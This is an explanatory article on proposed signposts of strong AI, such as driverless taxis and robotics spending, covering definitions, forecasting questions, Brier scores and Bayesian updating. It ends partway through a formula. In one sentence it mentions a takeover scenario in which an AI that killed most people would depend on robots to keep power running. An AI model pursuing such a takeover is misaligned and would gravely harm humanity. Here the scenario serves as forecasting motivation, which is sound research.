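# Driverless taxis, robotics spending and other proposed signposts of strong AI

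## What is a signpost of strong AI?

A signpost of strong AI is an observable development, named in advance, whose occurrence or absence should change a forecast of when strong AI will arrive. Strong AI is AI that can do nearly all the work that people can do. Two of the signposts that forecasters propose most often are driverless taxis that carry paying passengers and spending on robots by companies and investors.

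Suppose someone wants to know whether strong AI is ten years away or fifty. She may be choosing a career, or drafting a law. Nobody can observe the answer yet, but the two worlds should differ in things that people can observe. If some development is likely by 2030 in the ten-year world and unlikely by then in the fifty-year world, she can wait until 2030 and look. A development that is equally likely in both is no use to her, however impressive it is. (How far she should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is in one world than in the other.)

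### Strong AI, AGI and transformative AI

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently in 1980, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and can literally understand. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of advanced AI in *Position* and found Searle's impractical, because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Forecasters mostly care about what a machine can do, and the more common term for strong AI in that sense is artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

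AGI has no single definition either. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term in a 1997 article on military technology, used it to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised it among computer scientists, used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

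Transformative AI is a term for the size of the effect. At the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer definition, which any one of these would satisfy:

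- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

Because readers kept imagining a smaller change than Karnofsky meant, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* to show the scale they had in mind. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the Black Death or the two world wars. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, instead set the threshold at AI that replaces people in half or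 more of economically useful work. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with a further condition, that the transition take much less time than the earlier revolutions did, but his 2016 wording does not include it.

The disagreement that matters most for signposts is whether to define strong AI by its abilities or its effects. Morris and colleagues would count a system that could do most jobs as AGI even if law or custom kept it out of all of them, because requiring deployment would introduce hurdles unrelated to the technology. Karnofsky's short definition is met only once AI has changed the world. His longer one also covers ability, in its clause about jobs, and he concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI could also be transformative without being general, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at most other things.

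The definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. Legg's covers only mental tasks, and Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. OpenAI's wording seems to include the work of plumbers and drivers, but Morris and colleagues point out that the company closed its robotics division in 2021 and probably did not mean to include physical work. If strong AI includes physical work, driving a taxi is a small part of it. If only mental work counts, a driverless taxi is at best something that tends to accompany strong AI, and anyone who uses it as a signpost has to argue for that connection.

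Price also matters. Katja Grace noted in the online reading group she ran in 2014 on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that a machine that matches a person at any cost is very different from one that does so at a person's wage.

These fine distinctions move forecasts by decades. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* describes a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers. The median answer for when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. The organisers asked other respondents, chosen at random, when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median answer was about 2138. The first development should lead quickly to the second, so most of that gap of nearly 80 years presumably comes from the wording and from how little thought the respondents gave the questions.

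### Muehlhauser's essay, and the chess signpost

Before he joined Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. His 2013 essay for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?*, recommended looking for signposts. It starts from a disagreement in a 2009 conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable.

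Muehlhauser found no method that could settle when strong AI will arrive. Most surveys had drawn on enthusiasts, and hardware trends left out software. Forecasters needed a measure on which progress is regular enough to extrapolate and some level of performance robustly implies strong AI. As far as he knew, nobody had found one. He concluded that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away.

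To narrow that range, he turned to advice that the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had written for intelligence agencies. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes them as reporting that most experts who predict events five years ahead do only marginally better than "dart-throwing chimps". Horowitz and Tetlock recommended giving numerical probabilities that can be scored later, averaging many people's forecasts, and writing scenarios with "clear diagnostic signposts", so that policymakers can gauge which scenario they are moving towards.

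Muehlhauser attached a warning to this. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good had written that once a computer could play chess as well as a grandmaster, ultra-intelligent machines would be very close, but he was wrong. Chess was a bad signpost even though it met the first half of Muehlhauser's requirement very well. Progress was so regular that Ray Kurzweil, extrapolating in 1990, predicted almost exactly the right year (1997) for a program's victory over the world champion, while 28 of the 43 participants who guessed at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship named a year later than 1997. Allen Newell and his co-authors, whom Muehlhauser quotes in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), had seen in 1958 how chess might mislead. They hoped that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, but worried that there might be a trick that would be to thought "as the wheel to the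 human leg", which would be very effective and perhaps very simple but no help in understanding people.

Muehlhauser suspected that driverless cars were another such case. An AI scientist in the 1960s, he wrote, might well have taken a car as capable as Google's for the arrival of AGI. But Google had used what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in high precision beforehand. (He was writing years before anyone could hail such a car.)

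In September 2014 Grace's group read the essay, and in her notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* she proposed "Signpost the future" as a research project. It would study what an event happening, or not happening, by 2030 suggests about the path we are on. One participant wanted many very specific questions about specific technologies and tried to write one, about a camera system that would identify every person and object in a room and update its answer every ten seconds. He admitted that the question was still not fully specified. Researchers have since published lists of candidate signposts.

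### Benchmarks, trends and leading indicators

A signpost of strong AI is a possible event that someone has said beforehand, with a reason, would make strong AI look nearer if it happened or further off if it didn't. People often use the word more loosely, for measurements, trends, forecasts and events that nobody has linked to strong AI. For example, the number of paid driverless rides in a given week is a measurement, and its growth over several years is a trend. A company offering such rides in thirty American cities by the end of 2028 is a possible event, and a 60% probability that this will happen is a forecast. The event becomes a signpost only when someone explains in advance how it would bear on strong AI. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, also needs such an argument, because a high score only shows how one system did on one test.

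It also matters whether a signpost is a leading indicator, which moves before the development it is meant to track, or a lagging indicator, which moves after it. Karnofsky gives the example of water heated from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, which shows no bubbles, though someone with a thermometer can tell that it will boil if it reaches 212. In January 2020, there were relatively few COVID-19 cases and little sense of a global emergency, but the case counts were the leading indicator, and they were growing exponentially. The full hospitals and closed schools that much of the world saw later were lagging indicators.

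Researchers have no agreed way to measure progress in AI. Karnofsky has often seen one AI researcher call a new result huge while another called it a minor advance. AI also doesn't acquire abilities in the order that people do. For example, programs beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. He therefore thinks that transformative AI might not seem to be on the way until shortly before it arrives. If so, many of the developments people watch for would come too late to serve as a warning. A lagging signpost can still help confirm or refute a claim that strong AI is already here.

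### How a forecasting question works

A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date. After a talk in 2015, someone asked Tetlock whether American intelligence agencies would learn from his forecasting tournaments. He gave a 0.7 probability that in ten years national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005 (Long Now Foundation, 2015).

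This is much more definite than his first answer, "cautiously optimistic", but it is not yet a question that anyone could settle. It needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer. These would have to settle whether "likely (55–80%)" counts as a numerical probability, and what a tenfold increase means if the 2005 estimates contained no numbers. It also needs a resolution source, the dataset, report or panel used to determine the answer, which is a problem because most of these documents are secret. A question about driverless taxis also needs both, but the taxis can be observed in public.

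Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. If the event happened, Tetlock's 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it did not, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always gets 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures.)

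A single score depends mostly on luck, so forecasters average their scores over many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 0.7, and seven of them happen. Her average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A colleague who gave each event 0.9 gets (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, which is no better than the person who always answered 0.5.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by announcing a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and announces *f*, her expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. However, a forecast of strong AI by 2060 may not be scored until 2060. A forecast about a signpost can resolve in a year or two, so forecasters can build up a record on signposts while the main question is still open. Skill at forecasting signposts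 may or may not carry over to forecasting strong AI.

### Levels of driving automation

Questions about driverless taxis often borrow their terms from the engineering association SAE International, whose levels the US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six of them:

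| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or intervenes briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional | Does all the driving within set limits | Stays ready to take over after an alert |
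| 4 | High | Does all the driving within set limits, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full | The same, without set limits | Rides as a passenger |

*Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes the lower levels in one sentence: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Engineers call the limits in the table the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the makers designed the system. A driverless taxi that serves one city is at level 4. A level 5 car needs no driver anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage, though it may pull over in a white-out or a flood.

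"Level 4" alone is a poor signpost. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades, and a level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather may be harder to build. SAE International therefore wants any description to give a feature's operating limits along with its level. The manufacturer assigns the level, which reflects the roles the designers intended and doesn't measure how well the feature drives. A level 4 car can also have a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who helps when it gets stuck, so an empty driver's seat does not prove that no human is involved.

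### Why taxis and robots attract attention

Driverless taxis are unusually easy to check. Anyone on the street can see that the driver's seat is empty. Researchers can count the cars, rides and cities and, with more difficulty, the dollars spent on robots. Both signposts are also hard to fake for long. A firm that sells rides all day on public streets fails in front of passengers, police and anyone with a phone. By contrast, a company can film a robot forty times and publish the one good take, and a language model can score well on a test because its training data contained the questions.

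People have also long had expectations about the order in which AI would advance. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970 list of what machines would soon do, which puts greasing a car next to reading Shakespeare. Karnofsky finds that people casually imagine AI taking the jobs of truck drivers and assembly-line workers first, then teachers, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists. He writes that it would be "polite" of AI to advance in this order, but he doubts that anyone can count on it.

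When driverless cars fell behind schedule, the roboticist Rodney Brooks linked their delay to that of AGI in the title *AGI Has Been Delayed*. The podcast London Futurists recalls that some of its makers had expected self-driving cars to be the "canary in the coal mine" that would alert everyone else to the power of AI. Driving proved much harder than they had thought, and chatbots, particularly GPT-4, alerted people instead.

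## How have candidate signposts been chosen?

Chess became a signpost because playing it well seemed to require general intelligence. Since 2020, researchers have tried to choose signposts more carefully. Some started with what AI still could not do. Others started with what forecasters wanted to know, loopholes in earlier tests, or points on which experts disagree. Driverless taxis and robots do well under some of these methods but do not appear under others.

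### Mapping what AI still lacks

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find early warnings of transformative AI. They called these warnings canaries, a term they took from an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Both were dissatisfied with existing research. Some researchers had surveyed experts about when advanced AI would arrive, but without learning why the experts disagreed or what would change their minds. Others had measured progress on many fronts without working out which mattered most.

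They assumed that abilities build on one another. Their example from AI is stochastic gradient descent, a training technique that adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. It arguably laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. If some future ability would unlock many others in the same way, its arrival would be a warning that faster progress might follow. The method has three steps:

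1. Interview experts to collect milestones. Few people have any training in naming milestones towards human-level AI, so the interviewer asks machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about the human abilities they find missing in machines. Each limitation becomes a milestone.
2. Bring experts together to draw a causal map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, though it need not guarantee it. Experts who disagree about an arrow discuss it and, if necessary, vote.
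3. Find the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries.

Their longer article, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), reprinted in a 2024 book, also allowed bottlenecks to count as canaries. A bottleneck is a single milestone that blocks the way to a very important later one.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. The 25 experts interviewed included nine in machine learning, five other computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists and two mathematicians. The other four came from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. One opening question was what deep learning would never be able to do.

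The interviewees' answers produced 34 milestones, ranging from grammar and object permanence (representing things as still there when they are out of sight) to common sense and conscious perception. Some milestones probably describe the same ability, because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each interviewee's own terms.

They then drew the map themselves, without the group of experts that the second step calls for. From it they identified two canaries in 2020. One was symbol-like representations, the ability to form abstract, separable descriptions of what a system perceives. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it is relevant and revise it. Flexible memory had arrows to five other milestones: reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, learning continuously, reasoning by analogy, and coping with environments where rewards are unclear and come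 late. In 2021 they added a third canary, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Cremer and Whittlestone describe their map as one of many possible ones, and an earlier survey found that experts thought many different relationships between milestones plausible. A canary is a milestone with many arrows, so new connections could turn other milestones into canaries, as Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge. They also note that a canary might give very little warning if rapid progress followed it, and that a map of the most important unsolved problems could help people solve them.

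None of the canaries comes with a test, which is a more basic problem for forecasters. Two people could watch the same chatbot recall a conversation from last month and disagree about whether it has flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone left the benchmarks for later work, along with the idea of putting canaries on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts.

The target they chose covered only cognitive measures, so their map also left out driving and housework. They mention flexible robotics as another possible target for the method, and a map for that might look quite different.

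### Asking forecasters what is worth forecasting

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked specialists which questions about AI progress deserved priority. They used the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND originally developed for forecasting. In a Delphi process, experts answer separately, read an anonymised summary of everyone's answers, and respond again.

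The organisers invited 32 people, mostly with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, participants answered four open questions, including what researchers should prioritise and what they were neglecting. The organisers merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and sent them back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 scored the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

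This produced a research agenda but no list of signposts. The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62), followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54). Among methods, they gave 4.29 to "identifying clear and effective forecasting targets", but only 3.18 to prediction markets and 2.99 to forecasting tournaments, which both need such targets more than most methods do. Only seven or eight people scored each item, so small differences mean little.

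Gruetzemacher and colleagues also repeat four conditions for a good target from a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe. It should be well defined, possible to evaluate objectively, probable in the near term, and indicative of progress that is useful to decision makers. They add that such targets remain very difficult to write in practice, and suggest using another Delphi process to produce some and comparing them with the ones on Metaculus.

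Open Philanthropy later commissioned a list of actual questions. The result, *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023), contains several hundred, each with one, two or three stars for importance. Most three-star questions also have a code, which may mark the question as suitable for a forecasting tournament, mark it as impossible or too difficult to resolve, or recommend a rough estimate, longer research or data gathering.

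The authors call the boundary between resolvable and unresolvable questions "fairly arbitrary". Metaculus wants explicit and rigorous questions, while Manifold Markets, another forecasting site, is more "anything goes". For questions that no dataset could settle, the authors imagined a "resolution council" that would give its best judgement.

The year in which a given number of cities would have driverless taxis was rated highly, with three stars and the tournament code. The reason given is "Nice as a proxy, also fun for forecasters". The year in which somebody would sell the first 10,000 level 5 cars received one star, although the authors give a fuller argument for that question. If nobody can build a car that drives as well as a person in all circumstances by some year, they write, then probably nobody can build an AI capable of destroying the world by then. In a footnote, they call this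 "raw intuition". Another one-star question is whether romantic chatbots will bring in $1 billion a year before self-driving cars bring in $10 billion.

The questions about robotics markets all received one star:

- the value of the market for tele-robots, which people operate from a distance, in 2026, 2030, 2035 and 2045
- the average yearly growth of the market for nursing robots between 2024 and 2032
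- the average yearly growth of the market for self-steering farm equipment between 2024 and 2029.

None of the questions is about total spending on robots. The questions about what robots would do received higher grades. One asks for the chance that robots will do all the manual work in 35% of American factories, and it has two stars. Another, on the number of AI-run factories with no human supervisors on site, has three, though the authors marked it as hard to resolve. They are interested in factories partly because they worry about AI takeover. An AI that killed most people would endanger itself if robots could not do the work that keeps the electricity on. This is a reason to care about robots, but it has little to do with when strong AI will arrive.

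The stars are also a rough guide because they don't always match a question's relevance. Two questions with three stars ask how many computer chips and how many graphics processors are working in the world, but the authors describe the relevance of each as "not that high" and call it a neat warm-up. The question of whether a leading lab will use a learning algorithm that an AI invented has two stars.

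Some of the two-star questions are about how signposts relate to strong AI. One is how many years will pass between a model scoring 75% on a set of interview-level programming problems and AI being able to do 45% of all coding work. Another is how much more confident people should be in human-level AI by 2060 if world economic growth speeds up steadily from 2045. An answer to either would help a forecaster decide how to revise her forecast when news about the signpost came, but she would have to work that out herself for the question about taxis in cities.

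### Real work and its loopholes

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, approached the problem by asking why earlier milestones had failed. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, he concludes that a good one should meet four criteria:

- it is clear, unambiguous and straightforward to evaluate
- it indicates a real effect on the economy and society
- it bears directly on the question of interest, unlike a bar exam, which only stands in for practising law
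- nobody can meet it with a trick or a fluke.

The third criterion is the one that chess failed. Newman observes that people like artificial tests because they are easy to score. A chessboard or an exam booklet contains everything the program needs, which also lets it succeed by a method that is useless elsewhere. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam without the memory or the reliable reasoning that a lawyer needs. Newman doesn't think it is a coincidence that progress on chess and exams often exceeded expectations while progress on self-driving cars kept falling short.

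His example for the fourth criterion is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book written by a simple program called Racter. It would have met a signpost such as "the first published book by a machine", but it attracted interest only because a computer had written it. Milestones based on the first time an AI does something are especially likely to be met by novelties like this. By the same reasoning, a single driverless ride is weaker evidence than a service that runs every day in many cities.

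Newman then proposed his own milestones, mostly from paid work, and found that most of them had a fault he calls self-pollution. Suppose we measure AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can complete. If a project has 1,000 open requests and AI can complete 600, people will soon use AI to clear those 600, leaving 400 that it can't complete. The measure would therefore stay near zero however good AI became. A measure based on freelance jobs would have the same fault. Newman's friend David Glazer suggested counting the completed requests that AI had handled alone, which would work but would lag behind what AI can do.

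A count of cities with driverless taxis mostly avoids this fault. Companies may start with the easiest cities, so that each new one is harder than the last, but the cities they already serve stay in the count.

Newman thought that only two of his milestones met every criterion. One was an outstanding score on the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The other was a robot that can walk into a house that it and its makers have never seen and do the laundry. The Putnam is an odd choice because it is an exam and seems to fail his second and third criteria. AI systems have since gone beyond it to a harder milestone on his list, proving new theorems. The laundry is the only physical task on the list, and he introduces it with "I thought I may as well throw in one".

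### Starting from what experts disagree about

The most recent attempt comes from RAND. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) first identified the questions on which AGI forecasters disagree, which they call cruxes, and then looked for observations that would favour one side. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They describe three cruxes. The capability crux is whether existing methods, with more data and computing power, are enough to reach AGI. The diffusion crux is how fast AGI would then transform the economy. The takeoff crux is how fast AI would keep improving after reaching human level on key mental tasks.

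They list five areas to watch:

| Area | What to monitor | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorisation cannot solve | Capability: whether existing approaches can reason about new problems |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does; its part in new research directions | Takeoff: whether AI could speed up its own development |
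| Economic usefulness | Workers' productivity, depth of adoption, national statistics | Diffusion: the gap between what AI can do and what it changes |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether abilities keep rising with it | Capability: whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of skill in hacking, biology and autonomous operations | None of the cruxes, but important for security |

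This method comes closer than the others to producing signposts, because it states why each indicator would change somebody's mind. But the indicators lack thresholds and dates, so a forecasting tournament could not use any of them as they stand. They also become outdated quickly. Sarma and colleagues say the best models are well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but elsewhere they report that one model had scored roughly 85% on it by February 2026.

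The best evidence for the AI research indicator, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to the AI companies. Even good data could be ambiguous, since labs may need more automation just to keep up their existing pace.

Driverless taxis and robots are not on the list. They would fit best under diffusion, because people who expect AI to spread slowly argue that changing the physical world requires robots, factories and infrastructure, which take time to build. Fast growth in driverless taxis would be some evidence against this view. It would be less relevant to takeoff, which could begin inside a laboratory before the public saw any effect.

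Spending does better in a separate table, where Sarma and colleagues rate how robust various signals are. Capital investment in AI rates "high", as do trends in computing power, while forecasts of economic impact rate "low". The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is. Sarma and colleagues say the ratings do not measure how well a signal predicts when AGI will arrive, and they warn that investors can be irrational and that bubbles occur.

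Sarma and colleagues advise against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their significance once AI has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

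The authors still want governments to name some events that would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. After either event, planners who had assumed that AGI was far away would have to revisit that assumption, but they would not be committed to any particular action.

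### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, and published its first results in November 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts, made up of computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. The institute surveys the panel every month and plans to do so for three years. One of its questions is what share of ride-hailing trips in the United States will be driverless.

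Sarma and colleagues write that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI. Nobody has had evidence on how much weight to give each group. LEAP could help because both groups answer the same questions, so the institute can compare their records as the questions resolve. However, skill at these questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

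### The candidates side by side

The table sorts the main candidates by what they measure. The ones that outsiders can check most easily mostly measure deployment. There is a better argument connecting the canaries and the automation of AI research to strong AI, but outsiders cannot easily tell how far either has progressed.

| Measures | Candidate | Proposed by | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
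| Ability | Flexible memory and the other canaries | Cremer and Whittlestone | No agreed test |
| Ability | Outstanding score on the Putnam | Newman | An exam, and AI has moved past it |
| Ability | Laundry in an unfamiliar house | Newman | Somebody has to organise fair trials |
| Ability | Reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Sarma and colleagues | Models soon reach the top scores |
| Deployment | Number of cities with driverless taxis | Mathers and colleagues | Little argument linking it to strong AI |
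| Deployment | Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | LEAP | The same |
| Deployment | First 10,000 level 5 cars sold | Mathers and colleagues | The maker assigns the level |
| Deployment | AI-run factories with no supervisors on site | Mathers and colleagues | Hard to count |
| Deployment | Share of AI research that AI does | Sarma and colleagues | Companies hold the data |
| Money | Markets for tele-robots, nursing robots and farm machines | Mathers and colleagues | Each covers a small part of robotics |
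| Money | Cost of the largest training runs | Sarma and colleagues | Measures what goes in, not what comes out |
| Economic effect | Share of 2023's work that AI has automated | Mathers and colleagues | Each answer needs a research project |
| Economic effect | National productivity statistics | Sarma and colleagues | May lag by years |

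## How much should a signpost change a forecast?

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much to change her forecast when a signpost appears or fails to appear. The rule combines her old forecast with the likelihood ratio to give a new one.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. After an observation:

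new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if strong AI is coming, divided by its probability if strong AI is not coming. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 30% probability to strong AI within ten years. She thinks wide driverless-taxi service by 2030 has a probability of 0.6 if strong AI is coming in that time and 0.4 if it isn't. If the service arrives, she multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises them from 0.43 to 0.64, a probability of 0.64/1.64, or about 39%. If it doesn't arrive, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of the probabilities of its absence, 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and her forecast falls to about 22%. The right probabilities for real taxis depend on how much driving has in common with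 other work.

The table compares the taxis with a stronger indicator, also invented:

| | Taxis | Stronger indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if strong AI is coming | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability if it is not | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forecast if the signpost appears | 39% | 75% |
| Forecast if it does not | 22% | 12.5% |

If strong AI is coming, the stronger indicator is only slightly more likely to appear than driverless taxis. It is the better signpost mostly because it rarely appears when strong AI is not coming. A forecaster therefore needs more than a good argument that some development would accompany strong AI. She also has to estimate how likely that development is if strong AI is not coming.

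The same likelihood ratio changes a forecast by different amounts depending on the starting probability. A ratio of 1.5 raises a 1% forecast to about 1.5% and a 90% forecast to about 93%.

### Why the two possible results average out

Before 2030, the forecaster can work out how likely she is to see the taxis. The probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. Her average forecast after looking will be:

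0.46 × 39.1% + 0.54 × 22.2% = 30%

For the stronger indicator, the same calculation gives 0.28 × 75% + 0.72 × 12.5%, which is also 30%. For every signpost, this average must equal her current forecast. If she expected the news to raise her forecast on average, she would have a reason to raise it today.

So anyone who treats the spread of driverless taxis as evidence for strong AI has to treat their failure to spread as evidence against it, to be consistent. The two changes to the forecast can differ in size. For example, the stronger indicator has a 28% chance of raising her forecast by 45 points and a 72% chance of lowering it by 17.5 points.

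The news also arrives gradually. If driverless taxi companies start service in one city after another from 2027 to 2029, each launch makes wide service in 2030 more likely, and the forecaster should adjust her forecast a little each time. By 2030, she may learn almost nothing new from the official answer.

### Necessary and sufficient signposts

A signpost is a necessary condition for strong AI if strong AI can't come without it. Such a signpost is informative mainly when it fails to appear. Suppose that some development is certain by 2030 if strong AI is coming within ten years, but has a probability of 0.8 even if it isn't. A forecaster who starts with a 30% probability of strong AI within ten years should rise only to 35% if the development happens by 2030, but fall to zero if it doesn't.

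A signpost is sufficient if it appears only when strong AI is coming. Such a signpost is informative mainly when it appears. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that strong AI is coming, and that the signpost has a 20% chance of appearing if it is. Seeing the signpost raises her forecast to 100%, but not seeing it lowers her forecast only to about 26%, since it probably wouldn't have appeared even if strong AI were coming.

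Real signposts only approximate these cases. I. J. Good wrongly thought grandmaster chess was nearly sufficient. Mathers and colleagues treated the level 5 car as closer to a necessary condition for an AI capable of destroying the world. If they are right, the absence of such cars in 2040 would be quite reassuring, but their arrival could change a forecast much less.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains how people who write forecasting questions can adjust this balance. They can join two weak signs with "and" to make a narrower question, which is less likely to come true by accident. If the signs are strong but rare, joining them with "or" makes a broader question that is less likely to miss the development it is meant to detect. For example, "driverless taxis in fifty cities and robots that do the laundry in strangers' houses" would be stronger evidence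 than either half if it happened, but weaker evidence if it didn't.

### Signposts that repeat each other

Suppose that the forecaster sees two signposts, each with a ratio of 1.5. If they are independent within each of the two worlds, so that seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the other, she can multiply the ratios to get 2.25, and her forecast rises from 30% to about 49%. But if the second signpost only repeats the first, she should stay at 39%. The number of cities with driverless taxis and the number of paid rides almost repeat each other, since both grow when the same few companies expand.

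Most pairs fall somewhere in between. The correct ratio for the second signpost is the one that applies after she has seen the first. For example, the rides figure might then have a probability of 0.9 if strong AI is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio would be only 1.125, and her forecast would rise from 39% to 42%.

Agreement between forecasting methods raises the same problem. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they think this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. It does so only to the extent that the methods are independent. Researchers, traders and modellers read the same news about the latest AI systems, so part of their agreement may be the same evidence counted three times.

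### Conditional trees and the value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative real questions are. Its target was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, not the arrival of strong AI. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer asked each person for their probability of extinction, then for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would change that probability a lot. The interviewer then asked what event by about 2050 would change it further if the first had happened. These events and their probabilities form a conditional tree. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became one of the best questions.

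The researchers turned the ideas into 75 questions and used quick forecasts to choose which to study in detail. For the chosen questions, eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts did the same for a random selection.

From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the answer. If *p* is the probability of the event, *u* the current forecast of extinction, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ the forecasts with and without the event, then:

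value of information = *p* × D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *p*) × D(*u*₀, *u*)

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

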